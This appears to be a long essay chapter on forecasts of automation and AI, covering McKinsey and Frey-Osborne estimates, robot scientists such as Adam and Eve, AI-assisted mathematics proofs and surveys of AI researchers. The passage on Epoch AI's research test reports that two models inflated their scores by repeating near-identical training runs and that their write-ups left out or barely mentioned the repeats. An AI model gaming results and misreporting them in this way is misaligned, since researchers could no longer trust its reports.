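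Those who deny that the models understand usually take the second option. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text learns which words appear together but not what they refer to, because nothing in its training connects the word "shoelace" to a shoelace. On this view, the model answers correctly because people who did understand wrote millions of similar conversations. The view also fits some odd failures, such as when a model solves a hard problem but fails a slightly reworded easy one.

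The other side points to what happens inside the networks. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had built an internal picture of the board. When they altered that picture, the network's next moves changed to fit the new position. So predicting symbols can lead a network to represent what the symbols describe. A sceptic can answer that an Othello board is a small, orderly world and that a picture of it still isn't experience. The disagreement is then about what the word "understand" should mean. No exam result will persuade someone who thinks understanding requires contact with the world, but there is already a good deal of evidence for it if the model only has to use information correctly, including in new cases.

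The forecast doesn't depend on whether the program understands what it reads, because the project defined success as marks on an exam, and examiners see only what is on the paper. The University of Tokyo admits human applicants on the same basis, whether they understood the questions or had drilled thousands of similar ones. Arai came to suspect that many had only drilled. In a large 2017 survey of reading skills, she found that more than half of junior high school students failed to understand sentences taken from their own textbooks.

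## Consultancy models of which work machines would take

While Gartner's forecasts concerned one kind of job and the Todai Robot's target was a single exam, other researchers in the same years tried to estimate how much of all paid work machines could do. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, estimated that existing technology could do about half of the world's work. Neither figure was a forecast of unemployment, although many headline writers treated them as one.

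### From occupations to capabilities

In *A Future That Works* (2017), Manyika, Chui and colleagues at McKinsey used American government data that divide about 800 occupations into more than 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers or cleaning equipment. They judged which of 18 capabilities each activity requires, including understanding language, solving problems, sensing emotions and handling objects with dexterity. They also judged whether a machine would need each capability at a below-median human level, the median level or the level of the top quarter of people.

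Experts then estimated when technology would reach each level. A machine can take over an activity only when the last capability it needs has arrived, so the latest date decides:

date of an activity = max(dates of the capabilities it needs)

The technical automation potential is the share of total working hours spent on activities whose date has passed, meaning that existing technology could in principle perform them, whether or not anyone adopts it. Technology counts as existing once it has been demonstrated in a laboratory.

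The example below is a pharmacy assistant who works 40 hours a week. The hours and the date for dexterity are invented, but the dates for language and social reasoning are those McKinsey has given for its 2017 estimates.

| Activity | Hours | Last capability to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up and recording prescriptions | 10 | Retrieving information | before 2017 |
| Answering customers' questions | 16 | Understanding language | 2027 |
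| Unpacking and shelving deliveries | 8 | Dexterity | 2035 |
| Calming upset customers | 6 | Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 |

The technical automation potential of this job is 25% (10 of 40 hours) in 2017. It rises to 65% in 2027, when the 16 hours of questions are added, then to 85% in 2035 and 100% in 2050. Moving the language date from 2027 to 2023 brings the first increase forward four years but doesn't change when the shelf work can be automated.

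Real pharmacies would take much longer to change, so the model adds three delays. If engineers need three years to turn the language technology of 2027 into a product for pharmacies, it arrives in 2030. At that point it costs €30 for each hour of work it replaces, while the assistant earns €20. If the product gets 10% cheaper every year and wages rise by 2%, it becomes cheaper than the assistant in 2034. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Manyika and colleagues based their curves on earlier technologies, which took between about 8 and 28 years to spread almost as far as they ever would. If half of all pharmacies have the product after ten years, machines answer half of the questions in 2044, and pharmacy assistants have lost 8 of their 40 hours to this one technology.

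None of these delays is known in advance, so McKinsey's model has an early and a late scenario. In the early one, McKinsey makes aggressive assumptions about all of the delays and about the technology. In 2017, the scenarios gave a range of 2035 to 2070 for the year when machines would do half of the work people did in 2016.

### How far the language dates moved

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, revised the model after the release of ChatGPT. In 2017, McKinsey had estimated that technology might understand language as well as the median person by 2027 at the earliest. The 2023 report moved that date to 2023, so the earlier estimate was four years too late.

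The year 2027 was the optimistic end of a range, so the ten-year forecast missed by more than that date suggests. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, a collection of charts drawn partly from the same research, gives much later approximate dates for the 2017 forecasts, which McKinsey calls median estimates.

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | about 2055 | about 2025 |
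| Creativity | about 2048 | about 2023 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | about 2043 | about 2023 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | about 2050 | about 2033 |
| Coordinating with multiple agents | about 2045 | about 2035 |
| Generating language | unchanged | unchanged |
| Sensory perception | unchanged | unchanged |

For language understanding, the two publications probably describe different points in the same range. McKinsey's forecast was four years too late by its early date and about thirty years too late by its central date. Quoting only the change from 2027 to 2023 makes the 2017 experts look much more accurate than they were.

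The forecast dates for creativity and reasoning moved by 20 years or more, as did those for language. The experts had dated each capability separately, as if each needed its own invention, but one kind of program then improved several at once. The experts in Japan's 2015 survey had made the same assumption about interpreting, language teaching and bug fixing.

The 2023 dates are also judgements, and it's debatable whether any program was as creative as the median worker that year. For language, though, a model's passing the University of Tokyo's exam in 2025 is independent evidence that McKinsey was not far off.

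### What the revision did to the estimates of work

McKinsey's estimate of the share of working time that could technically be automated rose from about 50% to between 60 and 70%. McKinsey attributes most of the increase to language capability, which is needed for activities that take up a quarter of all working time. Many of these activities had lacked only that capability, so they all counted as automatable once McKinsey revised the date when it expected machines to have it.

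The biggest increases came in work that had looked safest. The potential to automate applying expertise rose by 34 percentage points, and the potential to automate managing and developing talent rose from 16% to 49%. Among groups of occupations, automation potential rose most for educators and trainers, by 39 points, followed by business and legal professionals at 30 and scientific and technical professionals at 29. It rose by 9 points for production work and by 4 for builders and farm workers. McKinsey had previously expected automation to affect people on lower-middle incomes most, but it now expected the largest changes in the work of highly paid, highly educated people.

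The date for automating half of all work moved much less than the dates for language. The midpoint went from 2053 to 2045, and the range from 2035–2070 to 2030–2060. Product development, costs and slow adoption still accounted for most of the time before automation, as they do in the pharmacy. None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to judge the forecasts.

The gap between the early and late scenarios for technology also narrowed, which McKinsey interprets as greater confidence among the experts. That confidence is strange, because the experts had just learned that their central estimates of when several capabilities would arrive were decades too late, which is usually a reason to widen a range.

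### Robots in the 2017 and 2025 estimates

McKinsey's chart of revised dates leaves out dexterity, mobility and every other physical capability, so the firm's estimates for whole types of work are better evidence about robots. In 2017 it estimated that predictable physical work, such as packing identical boxes or running a machine, took up 18% of working hours in the United States, and that existing technology could do 81% of it. Unpredictable physical work, such as building or looking after animals, took up an estimated 12% of hours, and existing technology could do 26% of it.

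This distinction has held up well, since robots spread through factories roughly as forecast while carers in nursing homes still do the lifting.

The 81% is harder to defend. In November 2025, McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours. It calls any machine that does physical work a robot and anything that automates other work an agent. Agents could do 44% of all hours and robots 13%. Comparing these figures with those from 2017 shows how much the firm's view of the two kinds of work changed.

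| American working hours | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work, share of all hours | 30% | 35% |
| Physical work that technology could do | 59% | 37% |
| Other work, share of all hours | 70% | 65% |
| Other work that technology could do | 40% | 68% |

The 59% is (18 × 0.81 + 12 × 0.26) ÷ 30, and the 37% is 13 ÷ 35. Robots did not get worse between 2017 and 2025, so some of the fall from 59% to 37% must come from changes in method. The earlier study sorted activities by type, while Yee and colleagues sorted them by the abilities they need. The 57% total also comes from their late scenario, and the early scenario's 65% would raise the shares somewhat. But McKinsey considered physical work easier to automate than other work in 2017 and harder by 2025, and only a large correction would remove that reversal.

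McKinsey's 2025 estimate of 57% is for the United States alone, where the comparable figure in 2017 was 46%. The 2023 estimate of 60 to 70% covered 47 countries, so the lower 2025 total doesn't mean that McKinsey came to expect less of language models.

Yee and colleagues say the figure for robots is low because most physical work requires fine motor skill, dexterity and awareness of a changing situation. They add that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge. Advanced models that are safe around people cost $150,000 to $500,000 in the United States, and the price would have to fall to about $20,000 to $50,000 for wide use. Unitree's much cheaper humanoid is not in this category.

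A job can have high technical potential for automation for years without employing fewer people. The number of radiologists employed in the United States grew by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, although software for reading medical scans improved quickly. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, has over 50% more radiology staff than in 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models to support image analysis.

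### Frey and Osborne's 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, judged whole occupations instead of activities. At a workshop in Oxford with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of 702 American occupations by hand, choosing only those they felt sure about. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

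For the other 632, they relied on three bottlenecks, or abilities that engineers would find hard to build within the next decade or two: perception and manipulation (such as finding and handling objects in a cluttered room), creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They did not treat hard-to-explain skills as a barrier in themselves, because software could increasingly learn such skills from data. Economists who cite Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can state, often do treat them as a barrier.

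Nine variables from the government's occupational database stood in for the bottlenecks:

- perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces and awkward positions
- creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others

A statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier learned how these nine numbers related to the 70 labels. Two occupations with similar numbers get similar scores, and the similarity between them falls quickly as their numbers move apart:

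similarity(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|² ÷ 2ℓ²)

Here x and x′ are the two lists of nine numbers, and ℓ sets how close they must be to influence each other. The classifier turns the score f into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives about 88%. (The full method also averages over the uncertainty in f.)

Frey and Osborne then added up the workers in every occupation with a probability of automation above 70%, and got 47% of American employment. This method counted every worker in an occupation just above the cutoff and none in an occupation just below it, such as maids and housekeeping cleaners, at 69%.

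To test the classifier, they repeatedly trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. It ranked an automatable occupation above a non-automatable one about nine times in ten. The test only measures agreement with the people at the workshop, however. If those people were wrong about lawyers, the classifier would be wrong about similar occupations too.

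The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn raised a different objection in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They pointed out that people with the same job title do different tasks. Two bookkeepers may both keep accounts, but one may also spend hours talking to clients. Using survey data on what individual workers do, they estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk. Their estimate still relied on Frey and Osborne's view of what machines can do, so it corrects the treatment of jobs but not the technological forecast.

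### The same occupations twelve years later

Yee and colleagues sorted occupations by whether agents, robots or people might do most of the work in future. Several of their examples also appear in Frey and Osborne's list.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Who might do most of the work, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 94% | Agents |
| Software developers (applications) | 4% | Agents |
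| Lawyers | 4% | Agents |
| Cooks (restaurants, in the 2013 list) | 96% | Robots |
| Registered nurses | 1% | People |

Frey and Osborne went wrong on work that seemed to require originality, persuasion or negotiation but that people do largely in writing. They gave writers and authors, for example, about a 4% probability of automation. Their mistake did not extend to all office work, since they put accountants, telemarketers and most clerks near the top of the list.

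"The Future of Employment" was right to treat perception and manipulation as bottlenecks for robots, but its classifier didn't always apply this idea well. It gave restaurant cooks a 96% probability of automation, yet the United States employs more of them now than in 2013. The classifier's nine variables include measures of dexterity but hardly describe the disorder of a kitchen, where a cook may have to find a half-used onion behind a pan. McKinsey's 2025 grouping may have a similar weakness, since it also puts cooks among the workers whose jobs robots could mostly do.

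The 47% estimate is almost impossible to check. Frey and Osborne gave no year, only "perhaps a decade or two", and they were estimating what machines could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. They did not try to model wages, regulation or public resistance, so today's high employment does not prove them wrong.

Frey and Osborne returned to the question in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They accepted that language models had weakened two of their bottlenecks to automation, since software could now write and draw well enough to do some creative work and could handle many on-screen conversations. They still expected people to keep an advantage in face-to-face dealings, where trust and long relationships matter, and in work that departs from existing examples. They also expected robots to keep struggling in unstructured surroundings. The correction is fair, though they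 made it after ChatGPT had made the mistake obvious.

### McKinsey's 2013 ranking

McKinsey had ranked software for office work above robots four years before it forecast that machines would take so long to understand language. *Disruptive Technologies* (Manyika et al., 2013) estimated the yearly economic value that twelve technologies could have by 2025. It put the automation of knowledge work, meaning software for tasks that involve complex analysis, judgement and problem solving, at $5.2 trillion to $6.7 trillion, and advanced robotics at $1.7 trillion to $4.5 trillion. Even the low estimate for knowledge work was higher than the high estimate for robots.

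McKinsey's ranking of knowledge work above robotics is a counterexample to the claim that forecasters of the period always expected more of robots. It is weaker evidence that McKinsey foresaw language models. The estimate for knowledge work assumed software could do the work of 110 to 140 million full-time workers, valued at nearly $48,000 each. Office workers are well paid, so automating a small part of their work can be worth more than automating a large part of lower-paid jobs. An analyst could therefore produce this ranking while expecting software to understand language only in the 2050s.

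The amounts were also too high for 2025. In 2023 McKinsey estimated that generative AI could be worth $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year across all work, slightly more than its 2013 figure for knowledge work. But this was again a potential future gain, and most companies had hardly begun to use the technology.

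## Machines that do research

When McKinsey revised its automation estimates in 2023, scientific and technical work had some of the largest increases. Machines that planned and ran their own experiments had existed for 14 years by then. Their builders imagined automated research as a robot at a laboratory bench, but the biggest results so far have come from software that works with text, formulas and code.

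### Robot scientists and the Nobel challenge

Adam, an automated laboratory at Aberystwyth University in Wales, was the first machine to form new scientific hypotheses and confirm them by experiment. *The automation of science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes its work on yeast. Yeast needs enzymes for its chemical reactions, and nobody knew which genes coded for some of them. Adam guessed the gene for an enzyme by looking for similar enzymes in other organisms. It then took a yeast strain without that gene from its freezer and grew it with and without substances connected to the enzyme. If the strain's growth differed from that of normal yeast in the way the guess implied, the result supported the guess.

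Adam measured growth every 20 minutes, which gave more than 10,000 measurements a day, according to the OECD. It tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12, as Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords* reported. The researchers then checked its conclusions by hand.

Its successor, Eve, looked for drugs. It tested part of a library of compounds, learned which chemical structures went with the desired effect, and used this to choose the next batch. One of its finds was an anti-cancer compound that also acts against malaria, according to Chemistry World's *Automated AI lab that learns and formulates hypotheses*. The Medicine Maker's *Rise of the Machines* reported that in 2015 Eve's makers were working on software that would let it read scientific papers. At the time, it could draw only on what people had put into its databases. Ross King, who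 led both projects, told the journalist Chris Lo that the robots were "not generally intelligent."

In *The robot scientist adam* (2009), Sparkes, Oliver and Pir of King's group expected robot scientists to be simpler to build than general AI, because a machine can do science without understanding social life.

Other researchers left out the robot and had software search data or possible designs. National Geographic's *Enter Adam, the Robot Scientist* describes a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson that found physical laws in recordings of moving objects such as a pendulum. The program started with random formulas, kept those that best matched how the measured quantities changed together, and recombined them. For a simple pendulum with angle θ, angular speed ω and length L, such a search can arrive at

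ω² ÷ 2 − (g ÷ L) × cos θ = constant,

where g is the strength of gravity. This is the conservation of energy, though people had already chosen what to measure. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote Melvin, a program that tried out arrangements of optical parts to design quantum experiments, and later extended it to other areas of physics, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025).

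Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony's computer science laboratories, set the most ambitious goal. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, Kitano (2016) challenged the field to build a system that could make biomedical discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The deadline usually attached to the challenge is 2050. Kitano called science "something akin to a cottage industry", held back by the limits of human thinking, and hoped that machines could work through far more hypotheses than people can. Besides setting this goal, the article forecast that "in the near future" AI would make a series of medical discoveries that saved millions of lives.

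A Japanese version, Kitano's *The Day AI Win the Nobel Prize and the Future of Humanity*, is among the papers of the Japanese Cabinet Office's council for the Moonshot research programme. In 2020 the programme set a target of developing, by 2050, an automated robot system that makes important discoveries in natural science. NISTEP's 2015 survey had included forecast dates for automating smaller parts of a researcher's job, such as checking papers.

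### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself has no finite value. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

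The zeros matter because they control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number x. Mathematicians showed in the 1970s that if the hypothesis holds, the estimate is never wrong by more than (√x × ln x) ÷ (8π) once x is above a few thousand. For x = 1 trillion, the error would be at most about 1.1 million in a count of nearly 38 billion primes.

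On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is hard to judge from outside how much the result depended on his guidance.

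Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the next day. Volunteers had to rule out two kinds of error. The proof might be valid but prove the wrong statement, so they compared its final theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. A bug in Lean might also let a false step through, so they ran the proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

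In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports running separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and a second checker accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results the theorems depend on. Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length, that appeared five days after the first.

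People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide, written with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It still reduced the argument to thirteen statements that it did not prove, although the Lean version did.

The timing surprised people who follow the subject closely. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected AI to take decades to do research mathematics. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the hypothesis around 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes. If that's right, the proof came about nine years earlier than they expected.

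### The cheapest way to connect a network

Three days after the Riemann proof, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for a much more practical-sounding problem involving minimum spanning trees. If an engineer wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that joins all the towns.

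A simple method finds it by sorting the links by price, then going through them from the cheapest and keeping each one unless it would close a loop. The slow part is the sorting, which takes roughly m × log₂ m comparisons for m links, or about 20 million for a million links. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to m. In the 1990s they found one that relies on random choices. Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm, which came decades later, is the first that doesn't need them.

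The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this on his blog that month. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the argument, so in this case people ended up with a proof they could read. The result will hardly matter to engineers. Since 2000 they have had a method without random choices whose running time is almost proportional to the network's size, and the gap is too small to matter for any network a computer could store.

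### A drug candidate for an eye disease

One of the best-known laboratory results comes from Robin, a group of AI programs from the American non-profit FutureHouse. According to Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Robin found a possible drug for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many people.

Robin read the literature on the disease and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away worn-out parts of the light-sensitive cells. It suggested drugs and the experiments to test them. People ran the experiments and gave Robin the data. It analysed the data and proposed another round, which led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil made the cells clear away more material in a dish.

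Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. That is an achievement, but Robin has not cured the disease. Many drugs that work on cells fail in patients, and only clinical trials can show whether this one helps.

Eve could run experiments by itself but could not read a paper, while Robin could read thousands of papers but could not do the physical lab work.

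### Research without a quick test

AI has become much better at software work that takes people hours. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites estimates by the research group METR that models in 2022 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, and that by early 2026 they did so on tasks that take about 12 hours.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people used one of two Anthropic models to make a training program run faster, a task that can be scored by timing the program. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

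Models do much worse when they have to invent a method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. It gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and asked each for a new training technique. A recent human technique, which neither model had seen, set the standard:

share of the human gain = (model's method − baseline) ÷ (human method − baseline)

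If the baseline scored 50 and the human method 60, a method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 35%, which fell to 15% after an adjustment because its method slowed down training. Fable 5 got 2%, in effect no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The models' working notes recorded that this would inflate the scores, but Sol's write-up left out the repeats and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. Repetition can't inflate results in Lean, because a wrong proof fails every time. This is probably one reason AI can settle a 167-year-old problem and still fail to improve a training method.

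The test covered only one technique, and newer models have appeared since. GPT-6 Astra scored higher but still didn't match the original human technique. It had probably learned about that technique from its training data, so its score is weak evidence that it can invent such techniques.

An even harder test is to give a model a research question and let it decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) took the questions from two unpublished papers and gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the model's results as conference reviewers would. They gave one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

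The model did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. But it gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests. In one project it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in the drafts, and the model responded by adding caveats when it should have started again. It finished with more than half of its budget unspent.

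Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions beforehand. The collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that the model would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, which was reasonable. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the model to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix, so even in the summer of 2026, most of these AI researchers underrated what it could do with code.

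Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that a machine had written the papers. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into much the same problems. The best-known counterexample is the AI Scientist, a system that produced three papers for a workshop at a 2025 AI conference. One of them scored above the acceptance threshold. So far, the system can do research only in computer science, according to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026).

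### More ideas than laboratories can test

Most scientists use AI for part of their work. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in Britain and the United States, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

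These are the scientists' own impressions, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, as Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A longer list of ideas can also be useful if the ideas are good, but someone has to choose among them, and AI is not yet much help with that. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers, and automatic graders agreed only weakly with their ratings.

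A simple formula shows why faster thinking does little for a laboratory. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k).

Suppose a biology project takes a year, with four months of reading, planning and analysis and eight months of experiments. If AI does those first four months of work 30 times as fast, p is one third and the whole project goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast software could not raise that above 1.5. In a computing project with 11 months of work that AI can do and one month that it can't, the same AI makes the whole project go about nine times as fast.

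The formula leaves out that AI can shorten the eight months of experiments by picking better candidates, so that fewer tests fail. Eve worked on this principle, and King thought in the 2010s that computers could probably already choose compounds better than experts.

Checking the result also takes longer in biology. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a predicted protein and test it in living cells. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can be too expensive for most researchers.

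### Do the same errors recur inside research?

Laboratory robots, like welding robots, succeed because the objects they handle are uniform and in predictable positions. The robot scientist Eve kept its samples in identical plastic plates with rows of small wells, and its arms moved these between fixed instruments. Handling an animal that struggles or tissue that tears is more like lifting a person out of bed, which robots find much harder. Sparkes and colleagues had expected a specialised robot scientist to be the easier project, but general language software now takes part in far more research than robots like Adam, which has since been retired, according to Discover.

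But the builders of Adam and Eve made few promises that went unmet. Both machines worked as described, and King set no date for his hope of teams of human and robot scientists. The limits of robots also explain only part of the delay in biology. Even a perfect robot would have to wait for cells to grow, and it could not shorten a trial that follows patients for two years. Software has limits too, since the models in Kirgis and colleagues' test failed even though they needed no robot.

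Kitano's forecast of a rapid series of life-saving discoveries was too optimistic if "the near future" meant ten years. It is too early to judge the challenge itself. The closest approach so far is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, for which Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But people chose the problem, designed the program and trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. In a later version of the challenge, Kitano wanted an AI scientist that could win the prize without the judges noticing that it wasn't human, according to OIST's *When robots become researchers*. Nobel committees often wait 20 years or more to reward a discovery, so to win by 2050, a machine may have to make its discovery by about 2030, although Hassabis and Jumper waited only four years.

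## What AI researchers and a sceptical roboticist forecast

Ministries, trade bodies and consultancies made most of the robot forecasts that went wrong, and many of them benefited when people believed those forecasts. If that incentive caused the errors, people with no robots to promote should have made better forecasts. We can test this with a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and with the forecasts of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who sells robots but has argued for years that people expect too much of them.

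### The 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 (21%) responded, 82% of whom worked at universities. The respondents estimated when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

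The researchers asked a random group of respondents about each milestone, so each date rests on only 24 to 52 answers. Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50% as the forecast. If three people put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50% and the forecast is 2030.

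For ten of the forecasts, the table requires a working demonstration, which is a slightly stricter standard than "feasible". The truck and retail dates come from a separate question about whole occupations.

| Task | Forecast | Reached by December 2026? | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | not at that speed | at least +4 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | no | at least +2 |
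| Beat the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2026 | −2 |
| Drive a truck for a living | 2027 | not due | none yet |
| Work as a retail salesperson | 2031 | not due | none yet |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | 2023 | −1 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | −3 |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | 2023 | −3 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 2049 | not due | none yet |
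| Do publishable research mathematics | 2059 | 2026, or not due | −33, or none yet |

The researchers forecast an average of 8.6 years for the three physical tasks at the top, and the same for translation, simple code and the school essay. They expected machines to master laundry first. Software did all three language tasks within seven years, while robots still fold clothes more slowly than a practised person.

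Running is the exception. In April 2026 a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor finished a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. Its average pace was equivalent to running 5 km in about 12 minutes, compared with the men's road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds. A race requires strong legs and good balance, but not the hand skills that laundry and LEGO mostly depend on.

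The forecast for truck driving will probably prove wrong. The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, but the forecast was for machines that could do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to reach that level in retail sales within 10 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 20. Ten years have now passed, and shops still need sales staff.

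Research mathematics has two scores because the wording is demanding. A machine must routinely and autonomously think of publishable theorems and prove them. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis exceeds any journal's standard, but people chose the problem and a mathematician guided the work.

Most of these researchers had no robot programme to defend. If anything, they had a reason to talk up learning software, their own field, yet they were too cautious about it. The robot industry's interests therefore can't fully explain the errors, but they could have contributed, since AI researchers read the same excited news stories about robots as everyone else.

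The respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey were also not roboticists, who might have known better. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 101 robotics experts and 200 authors from AI conferences a similar question about human-level AI. According to Grace and colleagues, the median forecast was 2065 among the roboticists and 2061 among the AI authors, compared with 2057 in their own survey. The difference is small, and the question concerned machines in general, so the answers don't show what roboticists expected of robots doing laundry.

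### How the dates moved

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in October 2023. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they widened the sample to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. In all three surveys, the team also asked about the distant goal of machines that outperform people at everything.

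| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do better and more cheaply | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do every task moved by one year over the first six years and by thirteen years in the seventh. The researchers hardly reacted to the language models of 2020 and 2021, which were described in their own field's papers, but reacted strongly to a widely used product.

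The dates for single tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of the 32 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year. The shift was small partly because Grace and colleagues kept every old milestone on the list, including those that machines had arguably reached. Respondents had to say how many years away each one was, so they could not give a date in the past.

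Even after ChatGPT, the researchers expected a robot to wire a new house (2040) before software could write a good machine-learning paper (2042) or prove theorems for top mathematics journals (2045). They expected software to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems, so the forecast was 24 years too late if the proof counts. It may not count, because the mathematician guided it and the question specified no further human input.

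### Tasks or occupations

In 2016, the same group of researchers forecast that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people in 45 years, but that they would not be able to do every occupation for 122 years. In 2023 the gap between the two forecasts was still 69 years. The two rows of the table above should be nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

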